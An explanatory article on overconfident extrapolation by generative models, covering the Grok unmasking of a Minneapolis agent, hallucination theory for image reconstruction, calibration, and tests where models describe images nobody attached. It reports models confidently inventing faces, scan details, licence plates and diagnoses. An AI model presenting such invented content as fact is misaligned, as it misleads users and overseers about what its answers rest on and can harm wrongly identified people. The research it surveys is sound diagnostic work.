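# Overconfident extrapolation by generative models and how to detect it

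## What overconfident extrapolation is

Generative models learn patterns from large collections of images, text or other data and produce new material that fits those patterns. Chatbots and image editors use them, as does some of the software that cleans up medical scans. Overconfident extrapolation happens when a generative model adds something its input does not show and presents it the same way as everything else. The addition may be a face behind a mask, anatomy that a scanner never measured, or the contents of a photograph that the user never attached. Some additions are harmless and a few are correct, but a reader usually cannot tell from the output alone which parts were added.

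On January 7, 2026, a masked federal immigration agent shot and killed a 37-year-old woman in Minneapolis. Users of the social network X uploaded frames from bystander videos and asked Grok, the network's chatbot, to remove the agent's mask. Grok returned a sharp, ordinary-looking face. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) describes several versions, including one of the man pointing, one of him smiling and one with both his hands on a phone. One post drew more than a million views, according to Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026).

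A name soon began circulating with the face. It was unclear where the name came from, though Gizmodo suspected that people had run the generated face through facial recognition software. The name was wrong, and at least two men who had no link to the shooting faced a wave of anger because of it, as NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports. One of them lost his Facebook account. Reporters later identified the agent, and his face did not match the generated one, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti’s killing is the latest altered photo*.

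### Why nothing could have recovered the face

Where a mask covers a face, the pixels in a photograph record light reflected from the fabric, so they show the fabric's color and perhaps a hint of the shape underneath. Two men with the same eyes, brow and hair but different mouths and chins would look nearly the same in photographs if they wore the same mask. A program that receives only such a photograph cannot determine which man is in it, and any single face it draws will be wrong for at least one of them. The same limit applies to a forensic artist and to any future model.

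The visible half of a face carries some information about the hidden half, since age, sex and build show in both. Cooper and Farid (2026), prompted by the Minneapolis case, measured how closely commercial AI tools could restore the hidden half. They used a face recognition system that scores the similarity of two faces from -1 to 1. Two photographs of the same person scored 0.71 on average, and two different people of the same gender and race scored 0.04. The researchers then removed the lower half of 400 faces and had the tools restore it. Compared with the originals, ChatGPT's restorations averaged 0.34 and Gemini's 0.52. Grok, which they could try on only 80 faces, averaged 0.51. On average, the restored faces resembled the originals more than a stranger's face would, but less than another photograph of the same person would.

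They also tested real masks, using press photographs of 91 masked US senators and the senators' official portraits. When the recognition system was set to accept one stranger in a hundred, 8.1% of the unmasked faces generated by ChatGPT and Gemini failed to match the senator's own portrait. At one stranger in a million, 52.3% failed. Ordinary pairs of photographs of the same person almost never failed at either setting. The one-in-a-hundred setting is of little use for identifying an unknown person, because a search through a million photographs would return about 10,000 false matches.

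Nearly half the unmasked senators did match at the strict setting, but this is weak evidence that the tools recovered anything hidden. The eyes and brows were in the input and count toward the score, and Cooper and Farid note that the tools may have been trained on these well-known faces. When they asked ChatGPT to unmask one senator 100 times, the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, even though the correct face was the same each time. The image models they tested are no longer the newest, and they accept that later ones may do better, but they attribute the difficulty to the nature of the problem rather than the power of the model, and the example of the two men supports this.

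Matching a masked face against a database of known people is different from reconstructing the hidden part, because the database supplies information that the photograph lacks. The two are easy to confuse. Futurism's *Uno Reverse* describes an activist who claims to reveal agents' faces whenever at least 35% of the face is visible. He has AI guess the rest, then runs the result through a face search engine. If the search finds the right man, the match comes from the visible part of his face and the database, since the AI's guess adds no observation of him.

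### How a model fills a gap

A model's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible outputs before it receives an input, and it learns these from its training data. An image model trained on millions of faces learns, in effect, which mouths tend to go with which eyes. A masked photograph narrows the possibilities, for example to adult men with a certain skin tone, at a certain angle to the camera. Many faces still fit, and the model produces one of them. It may produce a different one on another run.

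The model generates every pixel by the same process, including those the photograph fully determines. Nothing in the finished picture marks where the evidence stopped. Developers train these models to produce output that looks real throughout, which discourages any such mark, because a face that blurs below the nose does not look real. Generated text has the same problem, since a made-up date is as grammatical as a true one.

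Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) proved in *Looks Too Good To Be True* that any method with perfectly realistic output has at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem. Suppose the input doesn't determine what the lower face looks like. A method that doesn't have to look realistic can return the average of all the possible faces, which is a blur, and its error is the distance from that average to the true face. A method that has to look realistic must return one possible face, which also differs from the average, in its own direction, so the two deviations add up. The blur also lets a viewer see where the input lacked information.

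Medical imaging shows why sharpness is a poor guide to accuracy. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) cite a clinical comparison of standard MRI scans with faster ones that a neural network had cleaned up. Overall quality was as good or better in 95.7% of the fast sequences, yet 84.8% of them contained new artifacts. Not all artifacts look like disease, but in two patients the cleaned-up images showed marks in the temporal lobes that could be mistaken for it. Other scans from the same examinations confirmed that no lesion was there. Iagaru and colleagues argue that such details can result from the measurement itself, when it leaves several realistic images possible, and not only from the quirks of particular models.

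Some invented details are easy to spot. Later in January 2026, an AI-enhanced frame from a second Minneapolis shooting spread online. According to Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026), enhancing the blurry original had removed an agent's head and hands and merged a leg with a gun. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) classifies such visible damage as Type I, and details that look reasonable but are wrong as Type II. A careful viewer can often catch Type I errors from the picture alone. The face Grok generated was a Type II error, which only a comparison with the real man could expose.

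### Three faults

An invented detail can arise in three ways, and they call for different tests and different remedies.

With *missing information*, the input does not contain the answer. The masked face is the standard example. A photograph without the mask would help, but a better model would not.

An *unfamiliar input* is unlike the data the model learned from, though it may well contain the answer. Suppose a model that learned to sharpen brain scans is given an infant's scan. Even if the scanner measured the infant's anatomy correctly, the model may still make the image look more like an adult brain, because it learned only from scans of adults.

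An *unlearned fact* is one that has a definite answer the model never learned. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not memorized one cannot work it out. The researchers show that rarity alone predicts errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training.

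The faults can occur together. An infant's scan may be both blurry and unlike the training data, and then more training on infant scans will fix only part of the problem.

### What counts as a hallucination

Most people call all of this hallucination, but researchers disagree about what the word covers. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A user gives a model a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but someone who studies general question answering would not, because it is true.

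The strictest definition covers any content that the input does not support. Researchers on automatic summaries adopted it around 2020. Under this definition, if a summary adds a fact that is missing from the article, the addition is a hallucination even when the fact is correct. *VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, 2026) uses similar wording for image upscaling, covering both unsupported additions and altered details. But its check compares the result with the true high-resolution image, so an invented detail that happens to be right would pass.

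A second group of definitions counts only what is false. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which is close to the Merriam-Webster definition that Kalai and Vempala quote in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), "plausible but false or misleading". Definitions for images also differ on how much falsehood matters. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* counts only meaningful structure that the measurement does not justify, which excludes blur and small pixel errors. *Hallucination Score* (2025) is more lenient and accepts invented texture as long as it does not change the meaning of the scene or look wrong to a human observer, a standard that may suit everyday photographs but that I would not want a radiologist to rely on.

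Vuong, Ramanan and Narasimhan (2026) take an even more tolerant view in *FixAnything*. Their system cleans up video renderings of 3D scenes, where the camera may turn to a wall that no photograph covered. They call whatever the model must invent in such places hallucination, and they regard it as the useful part of the job. They consider it a failure only when it contradicts the observations. By this standard, the face Grok generated was not a failure, because it didn't contradict anything the camera had recorded.

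Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, add a case that the other definitions handle badly. They found that leading models readily describe images that nobody supplied, and they call such a description a mirage if the model gives no sign of doubt. An ordinary hallucination puts a wrong detail into a real task, whereas in a mirage the model gets the task itself wrong by proceeding as if it had an image. The answer may still be correct, for instance when the question gives the diagnosis away, but the mirage is still a fault because the user wrongly believes that the answer rests on an X-ray.

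| What counts as a fault | A false face behind a mask | A guessed face that happens to be right | A correct diagnosis from an X-ray that nobody attached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any unsupported content | Fault | Fault | Fault |
| Only false content (Kalai and colleagues) | Fault | No fault | No fault in the diagnosis |
| Only content that contradicts the observations (Vuong and colleagues) | No fault | No fault | No fault, as there is nothing to contradict |
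| Description of an absent input (Asadi and colleagues) | Does not apply | Does not apply | Fault |

Liu and colleagues ask what the claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" means. The table suggests that it means little unless readers know which row the testers meant.

*Unsupported content* is any part of an output that the input does not determine, whether it is true or false. A *hallucination* is unsupported content that is false and that the model presents as fact. A *mirage* is a description of an input, usually an image, that the model never received. Unsupported content is the broadest of these terms and the most practical for testers, because they can often establish that the input left a question open without knowing the answer. To show that an output is false, they need to know the truth, which is often unavailable.

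### Calibration and the two kinds of uncertainty

A model that fills gaps does less harm if it also reliably indicates how sure it is. If a weather forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about 70 of them, her 70% forecasts are well *calibrated*, meaning that her stated confidence matches how often she is right. If it rains on only 40, she is overconfident.

Real forecasters are well calibrated in some cases but not others. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 14 months of forecasts with the rainfall at 42 places in the United States. For the near term, forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. But when the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, rain fell only 5.5% of the time. A single dry day could not have shown this error, because calibration is a property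 of a set of forecasts.

A forecaster can also be calibrated without being useful. Rain fell in about 21% of the periods that Bickel and Kim examined, so a forecaster who always gave a 21% chance of rain would have been calibrated overall but would not have helped anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

*Coverage*, the matching idea for ranges, is the share of predicted ranges that contain the actual value. Suppose the forecaster predicts a high between 15 and 20 degrees and promises that such ranges will hold nine days in ten. If the high falls inside her range on only six days in ten, her ranges are too narrow. She could fix that by predicting a high between -40 and 50 every day, so coverage means little unless you also check how wide the ranges are.

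Her uncertainty has two sources. On some mornings, rain and sunshine are both possible given the pressure, wind and cloud, and no forecaster with the same readings could do better. This is *intrinsic ambiguity*, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. She may also be new to the region, with only one season of records to learn from. This is *estimation uncertainty*, or epistemic uncertainty. The two have different remedies, as *JUCAL* (2026) explains. More years of the same records reduce estimation uncertainty but not intrinsic ambiguity. To reduce the ambiguity, she has to measure something more, for example with a weather balloon.

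The masked face is a case of intrinsic ambiguity, so more training portraits would not determine the shape of the man's chin. The forgotten birthday and the infant's scan mostly involve estimation uncertainty, which suitable training data could reduce.

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the chosen model, according to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), because a model that tracks more of the underlying causes can explain what a simpler one has to treat as noise. Researchers also disagree on how to measure estimation uncertainty. Some measure how strongly the plausible models disagree, and others measure how many plausible models are left. *Position* (2025) reviews these definitions and shows that the same case can have the most possible uncertainty under one and the least under another. It is safer for a tester to ask whether more training data or a further measurement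 would change the answer.

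## Working out what the input can determine

Anyone can see what the photograph of the masked face leaves out. With most instruments, the gaps are harder to see. An MRI scanner records numbers from which software computes a picture, and nobody can tell by looking at those numbers which features of the brain they don't determine. But a tester can often work out the gaps from a description of the instrument, before running any model. This is worth doing first, because no change to the model will recover what the instrument didn't record.

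The description is the *forward model*, the rule by which the true object produces the measurement. In symbols,

y = f(x) + e

where x is the true object, f is what the instrument does to it, e is noise and y is the measurement. For a small, blurry photograph, x is the sharp scene, and f blurs it and keeps fewer pixels. For a fast MRI scan, f breaks the image down into wave patterns, from broad to fine, and keeps only some of them.

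Both examples use linear instruments, meaning that f only scales and adds pixel values. For such an instrument, the *null space* contains every change to the object that has no effect on the noiseless measurement. The *feasible set* contains all realistic objects that could have produced the actual measurement, allowing for noise up to a stated limit. The null space depends only on the instrument, while the feasible set also depends on the measurement, the noise and what counts as realistic.

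### Two pixels

Suppose a scene has two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a noiseless sensor records only their average. If the sensor reads 0.5, any two brightnesses that add up to 1 fit the reading, including black and white (0, 1), white and black (1, 0), and uniform gray (0.5, 0.5). The null space consists of the changes that brighten one pixel and darken the other by the same amount, so the reading carries no information about the difference between the pixels. If a program reports a difference, it comes from the program's prior.

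By Bayes' rule, the probability of a scene given the reading is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability that the scene would produce that reading. Both (0, 1) and (1, 0) are certain to produce 0.5, so if one was nine times as likely as the other before the reading, it is still nine times as likely afterward. The table shows a well-trained program's answers after it has learned from three different collections of scenes.

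| Training scenes | Answer to a reading of 0.5 | Confidence that the right pixel is brighter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform surfaces in all shades of gray | (0.5, 0.5) | 0% |
| Black-and-white edges, half of them with white on the right | (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 50% |
| Black-and-white edges, nine in ten with white on the right | (0, 1) | 90% |

The 90% may be well calibrated. If new scenes resemble the training scenes, the program will be right nine times in ten, even though the sensor contributed nothing to the choice. But in a place where nine edges in ten have white on the left, the program will be wrong nine times in ten at the same stated confidence, and the readings will look the same as before.

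A different reading can narrow the possibilities much further. If the same sensor reads 0.05, neither pixel can be brighter than 0.1. The null space is the same, but the feasible set is now very small. A tester therefore has to consider the particular measurement as well as the instrument's specifications.

### Agreement with the measurement

One way to check a reconstruction without knowing the truth is to apply the forward model to it and compare the result with the original measurement. If they match to within the noise, the reconstruction is *consistent*. *Trustworthy Image Super-Resolution via Generative Pseudoinverse* (Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti, 2025) treats consistency as a necessary condition for trust. It can't be sufficient, since (0, 1) and (1, 0) are both consistent with a reading of 0.5 and at most one of them is true.

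*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) separates the errors that this check catches from those it misses. Suppose the true scene is (1, 0) and a program returns (0.2, 0.9). The output averages 0.55 instead of 0.5, so comparing it with the reading shows that it is 0.05 too bright on average. The remaining error, -0.85 on the left and +0.85 on the right, lies in the null space, and only someone who has the true scene can calculate it. Subtracting 0.05 from each pixel gives (0.15, 0.85), which matches the reading exactly but is still nearly the reverse of the true scene.

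Bhadra and colleagues map these two errors separately across a full image. A hospital could map the errors in the measured part for any patient, but mapping the null-space errors requires the true anatomy, so that map is for laboratory tests. Bhadra and colleagues also count as unmeasured anything the instrument records so faintly that noise would swamp it.

They tried the maps on simulated MRI scans that kept a third of the data. A neural network trained on 2,500 images of adult brains made smaller null-space errors on new adult scans than two methods that use no training images. On scans of children with epilepsy, which came from different scanners, it lost that advantage and added false structures. The researchers also deliberately added an error to the simulated measurements. This error produced a false structure in all three methods' images, and the structure showed up on an ordinary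 error map but not on the null-space map. So a false structure in a scan may come from a faulty description of the instrument rather than from the prior.

Developers can build consistency with the input into a model. Floros and colleagues did this for faces enlarged from 16 by 16 pixels to 128 by 128. Their system first learns to split an image into the part that the small picture determines and the part it doesn't, and then generates only the second part. They shrank the results back to the original size and measured the mean squared difference from the small picture, in hundred-thousandths. An older method called PULSE scored 161.1, and the best competing method scored 2.14. Theirs scored 0.31, or 0.06 with more computation. The extra computation made the faces slightly less similar to the originals, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 23.16 decibels instead of 24.09.

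Each large image here has 64 times as many pixels as the small one, so even perfect agreement between them fixes only one number in 64. The system has to fill in the other 63 from its prior.

### Why some false details are unavoidable

Studying invented details directly requires labeled examples, and *HalluGen* (2025) points out that labeling takes experts, who often disagree. Iagaru and colleagues instead calculate how large an invented detail can be, using only the forward model and a collection of realistic objects.

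Here, a *decoder* is any method that turns a measurement into one or more reconstructions. A decoder hallucinates by *detail transfer* if it adds a false detail to the true object and the result, the false object, still looks realistic. The hallucination has size η if, over some range of noise, every reconstruction lies within η of the false object and the one farthest from the true object is at least η away from it. At least one reconstruction must also match the false object exactly. For the two pixels, the distance between two scenes is the larger of the differences in each pixel, so (0, 1) and (1, 0) are 1 apart.

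If the decoder is consistent, a false detail in its reconstruction can barely change what the instrument measures. The true object and the reconstruction both fit the measurement to within the noise limit, so their noiseless measurements can differ by at most twice that limit.

Iagaru and colleagues then prove that a consistent decoder with realistic output transfers a detail if and only if it is accurate on the object that really has the detail. Accurate here means that the decoder reproduces that object perfectly for at least one noise value and stays within η of it for all the noise values considered, where η is at most half the size of the detail. With two pixels, for example, a decoder that correctly returns (0, 1) when the scene is (0, 1) must also return (0, 1) when the scene is (1, 0), because both scenes give it the same number.

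This result lets a tester look for hallucinations without knowing the truth about a new patient. The tester takes a known image that the decoder reconstructs well and removes a detail. If the altered image is still realistic and its measurement has hardly changed, the decoder will add that detail to images of people who don't have it. A high score on a test set can't rule this out, because the decoder may score well by accurately recovering the same details that it falsely adds to other images.

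The size of these errors depends on the *diameter* of the feasible set, which is the distance between its two most different members. The largest diameter over all possible measurements is the *worst-case kernel size*. A realistic, consistent reconstruction lies in the same feasible set as the truth, so it can't contain a false detail larger than the worst-case kernel size. For the two-pixel sensor, this limit is a weak guarantee because it equals 1, the full range from black to white. For the specific reading 0.05, the limit is 0.1.

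The worst error is at least half the diameter. For example, if two realistic scenes that are 1 apart fit the same reading, any single answer is at least 0.5 from one of them. Iagaru and colleagues use this to prove that some decoders must hallucinate at every size below half the diameter. One kind is too stable, meaning its realistic answers barely change when noise changes the measurement. Another is consistent but too concentrated, meaning its realistic answers to one measurement all lie close together. In both cases, the answers are too close together to reach both ends of the feasible set, so they will be wrong for an object at the far end.

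A decoder can avoid this by returning answers spread across the feasible set, or a compromise such as gray where only black and white are realistic. Training a network on deliberately noisy data, a common way to make it stable, does not prevent it. The floor falls only if the measurement improves or someone can show that some of the candidate objects are impossible. The unavoidable details that Iagaru and colleagues call small are small only compared with the feasible set. In their MRI experiments, the details that a scan could miss included blood vessels and a cyst.

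### Estimating the gap from examples

Nobody has a complete list of realistic brains or landscapes, so the algorithms that Iagaru and colleagues propose work with a finite collection of images. They apply the forward model to every image and keep those whose results match the measurement to within the noise. The estimated diameter is the largest distance between any two of the images they keep. As the collection grows, the estimate rises toward the true diameter, provided every kind of realistic object has some chance of appearing.

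Since the estimate can only be too low, a large value is more trustworthy than a small one. If the search finds two very different images that fit the measurement, the measurement is ambiguous, even if the collection is incomplete. If it finds only similar images, the collection may be missing a very different image that also fits. If it finds no match, the tester has learned nothing about the measurement.

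The researchers first tried this on handwritten digits, which they shrank from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12. They trained three copies of a network to restore the digits, one without noise, one with noise at level 0.3 and one at 0.6. Without noise, the worst-case kernel size was zero, because no two digits in the collection shrank to exactly the same image. The copy trained without noise did not hallucinate in its first 100 test images. The closest pairs of shrunken digits differed by only 0.2 to 0.4, so even slight noise could hide the difference. The copy trained at 0.3 invented details in some images, and the copy trained at 0.6 did so more often and more severely.

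None of the copies had been trained on 1s, 3s or 4s, yet the noiseless copy restored these digits accurately, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the errors. The researchers counted hallucinations by eye, though, and found some cases ambiguous. They also confirmed the link with accuracy. They took a wrong digit that the noisiest copy had produced, shrank it, added noise 50 times and ran the network again. Every result was closer to the wrong digit than to the true one.

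Indistinguishable pairs were harder to find among brain scans. In a collection of more than 16,500 slices, even the closest pairs of simulated fast scans differed by more than noise could explain, so the researchers made their own pairs. They took a detail from one scan, kept only the part that lies in the null space and blended it into another scan. If the result looks like a real brain, it and the original can't be distinguished from the fast scan alone. The researchers could add or remove blood vessels and add a cyst near the center of the brain. The output of a U-Net, a widely used type of reconstruction network, showed no sign of the change. A mass from another patient came out badly distorted because the fast scan records much of it, and no consistent decoder could have falsely added that mass in its original form.

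They also swapped the central ventricle, a fluid-filled chamber, in 2,000 scans, and kept 1,686 pairs after filtering. The network's worst error on a pair was usually somewhat above the lower bound, half the diameter of the estimated feasible set, but of the same order of magnitude. The full diameter didn't work as an upper bound because each estimated set had only two members.

The figure of 1,686 out of 2,000 is not a hallucination rate, because the researchers deliberately made the pairs nearly indistinguishable and dropped those for which the network's two outputs differed too much relative to the detail. They also simulated a scanner with a single receiving coil. Clinical scanners use several, which record more about the brain, so the real gap is probably narrower.

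The satellite experiment shows how cutting images into patches can make a small collection more useful. The task was to sharpen Sentinel-2 images from 10 meters per pixel to 2.5. With only 179 pairs of images, a search for matching whole images was unlikely to succeed. The researchers cut the pairs into more than 160,000 patches, each 16 pixels wide at high resolution and 4 at low resolution. They then found many patches that looked different at high resolution but nearly the same at low resolution. The sharpening model's worst errors were close to the floor, which suggests that its outputs were near the middle of the feasible set and somewhat blurred.

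Pasting worked here too, and it showed which parts of the picture a user could trust. The researchers could change buildings from good condition to bad with almost no effect on the low-resolution image, so no method can determine the buildings' condition from that image alone. When they tried to erase a group of houses, they could only blur it. A consistent decoder has to show some structure like that there, so a user can trust that part of the picture.

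### New artifacts in hospital scans

Evidence from hospitals is less clear-cut. The clinical comparison mentioned earlier, in which 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artifacts, tested Deep Resolve Boost, Siemens Healthineers software that reconstructs images from shortened MRI scans. Hakim and colleagues, quoted by Iagaru and colleagues, rated the quality of its accelerated images as good or fair in 94.5% of cases. The artifacts commonly affected the brainstem and deep gray matter, and were more pronounced in 27.3% of the accelerated sequences. The hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were also less clearly outlined. The case report *Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI* describes a false sign of cartilage separating in a joint.

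We can't tell from these percentages how many of the artifacts were unavoidable. Comparing each image with the scanner's raw data would help. If an artifact contradicts the raw data, the software or its description of the scanner is at fault, and a better version could remove the artifact. If it fits the raw data, the scan may have been too short to rule it out. Only further measurements can then show whether the mark is real, as other scans did for the two patients with false marks in the temporal lobes.

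### What realism costs

A sharp image is easier to sell than a blurry one, but its average error can be larger. In the two-pixel example, suppose that only (0, 1) and (1, 0) are realistic and that they are equally common. A program that always answers gray is off by 0.5 in each pixel, for a squared error of 0.25 per pixel. A program that picks one of the realistic scenes at random has a squared error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so its average is 0.5, twice that of the gray answer.

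Cohen and colleagues proved their general version of this result for a strict sense of realism, in which the outputs for every measurement must vary exactly as the possible true objects do. A program can look realistic without meeting that standard. Suppose the true scene is (0, 1) nine times in ten and (1, 0) otherwise. The best compromise, (0.1, 0.9), has an average squared error of 0.09. Giving each answer as often as it is true, as strict realism requires, doubles this to 0.18. Always answering (0, 1) gives an error of only 0.10, and every output looks real. But that program is wrong every time the scene is (1, 0), so if (1, 0) stands for a rare disease, it misses every case despite its low average error.

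Cohen and colleagues also compared existing methods on two tasks, enlarging photographs fourfold and filling in missing regions. No method combined low uncertainty with high realism, and among the best ones, a modest gain in realism came with a large rise in uncertainty. Their theory defines uncertainty through entropy, which is very hard to estimate for images, so the experiments used an upper bound. The results therefore support the trade-off but don't measure its exact size. In theory, the trade-off gets steeper as the number of dimensions grows, so it should be more severe for larger images.

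The right balance depends on the use, and even Floros and colleagues accept that strict agreement with the measurement may not be ideal everywhere.

### Which objects count as realistic

The main objection to these bounds is that they depend on which objects someone counts as realistic. If every pattern of pixels counts, almost any measurement leaves an enormous range of possibilities and the bounds are useless. If only healthy brains count, the feasible set contains no tumors, and the calculation can't show that the scan might miss one. For the noiseless digits, adding a single image to the collection, made by altering an existing digit within the null space, would raise the kernel size above zero because two images would then have the same measurement.

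This objection weakens the ceiling much more than the floor. The ceiling is a claim that no false detail can exceed a certain size, so the tester needs the complete set of realistic objects, and missing one rare disease can make the claim false. For the floor, the tester only has to show that the measurement is ambiguous, which takes two realistic objects that both fit it. A radiologist can judge whether each image could come from a real patient, and anyone who rejects the result has to say which one could not and why.

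The satellite patches show why that judgment has to take the surroundings into account. Because the algorithm treats each patch separately, it may propose farmland in the middle of a forest. Iagaru and colleagues consider that unlikely but physically possible. A map user might reasonably exclude it, which would shrink the feasible set, but someone looking for illegal clearings would want to keep it.

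A distance averaged over the whole image can hide a small lesion, so Iagaru and colleagues measure differences within a region of interest and let experts decide how large a difference is dangerous. They also had to choose a noise limit, and there was no established value for the MRI scans.

The bounds don't account for probability. An object that occurs once in a million cases widens the feasible set as much as one that occurs every day. The bounds can show that a scan can't rule out a cyst, but not how likely the cyst is. Estimating that likelihood requires a prior, which posterior sampling uses to draw many complete answers.

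### Inputs without a forward model

An open question in text has no noise limit, null space or diameter to calculate, because the question is not a measurement of the answer. When a user asks a chatbot for a stranger's birthday, for example, no rule f turns the true date into the words of the question.

Summaries come a little closer, because the article limits what a faithful summary can contain. If two conflicting statements are both compatible with the article, the article doesn't settle the point, and a summary that asserts either one has added something. This is the same reasoning as with the two pixels, but it relies on a careful reader instead of a formula.

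Equations can help with only some questions about images. A tester could use the physics of X-rays to work out whether a shadow of a given size would be visible on a chest X-ray, but no equation describes how pneumonia, in all its forms, produces the shadows that lead a doctor to diagnose it.

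## Removing the input to see whether the answer changes

A tester can find out what a model would have answered without the X-ray, even though no formula gives the feasible set for a question about pneumonia. The tester asks the same question with and without the image and changes nothing else. Without the image, the model has only its prior and the wording of the question. If the two answers agree, the image may not have mattered. When the image is missing, the model should usually say so, but many models don't.

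### Questions about images that nobody attached

Asadi and colleagues built a set of 200 such questions, called Phantom-0, with ten in each of 20 categories. The subjects include chest X-rays, tissue slides, license plates, paintings and satellite views. They sent each question as plain text with no further instructions, except that if a question could make sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image."

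GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The *mirage rate* is the share of responses that did neither. Asadi and colleagues tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that on average the models confidently described absent images more than 60% of the time.

The descriptions were specific. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas license plate as BYR 3342 and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed the microscopic features a textbook would give for its answer.

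The rate at which models answer as if the missing image were there depends heavily on the prompt. When the researchers added a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate reached 90 to 100% for most models. Models reported the missing image more often in the companies' own chat apps than through the programming interface, but adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" was enough to raise the rate in the apps to a similar level. Software may well add such a line even when an upload has failed, so a tester should remove only the image and keep everything else the real system sends.

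Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to make a diagnosis from an image that was missing. They tested five kinds of image (skin mole, electrocardiogram, brain MRI, chest X-ray and pathology slide) and repeated each request 200 times with different random seeds. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single answers, but the diseases together outnumbered them. Melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment came up often. The prompt stated that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, so these results apply better to a failed upload than to a user who forgot the image.

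Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, suggest that the skew toward disease comes from the training data, since people mostly collect and publish medical images that show something noteworthy. They attribute mirages in general to ordinary training, which pairs every question with the right image and so never teaches the model to object when an image is missing. Scoring that rewards guesses may add to the problem.

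Ordinary training also gives the model little reason to look at an image when the question nearly gives the answer away. Ahmed and colleagues prove that

L(text only) − L(best) = I(A; V | Q)

where L is the average training loss, "text only" is the best model that ignores images, and "best" is the best model overall. The right-hand side is the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. Suppose the answer to a certain kind of question is yes nine times in ten, and the image always settles it. Looking at the image then lowers the loss by 0.47 bits per question. If yes and no were equally common, it would lower the loss by a full bit.

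Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only on questions paired with the correct images. Its mirage rate on blank and mismatched images rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. This fits their explanation, but the training answers were only a few words long, and telling the original model to answer directly raised its rate to 89.9%. A habit of giving short answers may therefore account for much of the rise.

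Mirage rates are also imprecise. With ten questions per category, a single answer changes a category's rate by ten percentage points. The automatic judge makes mistakes too. Ahmed and colleagues gave the Phantom-0 judging instructions to GPT-4o mini and compared its verdicts with human labels on 420 responses. The model caught 96% of the mirages that people had identified, but only 48% of the responses it flagged were mirages. Many of the false alarms involved images that were wrong rather than absent, which the instructions don't cover, so the overcount on Phantom-0 is probably smaller.

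### Newer models

Ahmed and colleagues also removed the images from 4,751 questions from ten benchmarks and gave the questions to five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On average, the models answered 33% of the questions from TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, without mentioning that the image was missing. For MicroVQA, which asks about microscope images, the figure was 86%.

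GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 78.9% of the questions when the image was removed and to 38.4% when it was included, so its empty replies aren't necessarily refusals. The evidence of appropriate caution is clearer for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered without the image least often on the benchmarks where the image helped it most.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states in its summary that Mythos 5.1 is less likely to "hallucinate inputs" than previous models. The summary gives no rate, and inputs include more than images. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes the tests for this. Anthropic uses 500 prompts that refer to missing attachments or contain unfilled placeholders, and another 500 that require tools the model doesn't have. The same approach would suit a system that reads spreadsheets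 or contracts.

These results can't be compared directly with the Phantom-0 rates, so they don't show how much newer models have improved. Anyone who relies on a particular model should measure its rate, which takes only a few hundred questions.

### How much of a score survives without images

A model that answers without the image may still be right, and a benchmark will then give it credit for seeing. Asadi and colleagues measure this with the *mirage score*:

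mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

MedXpertQA-MM is a set of 2,000 medical questions with five answer options each. GPT-5.1 answered 877 of them (43.9%) correctly without the images. With the images it answered 65.5% correctly, so its mirage score is 43.9 / 65.5 = 0.67.

This overstates how much the text reveals, because random guessing would get 20% with or without the removed input. Subtracting 20 points from both accuracies gives 23.9 / 45.5, or about 0.52. With the text alone, GPT-5.1 achieved about half of its advantage over guessing.

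The correction matters most when questions have few answer options. Asadi and colleagues used a version of VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, that consists of yes/no questions. If a model scores 75% on such a test with images and 50% without them by guessing at random, its mirage score is still 0.67, even though it got no information from the text.

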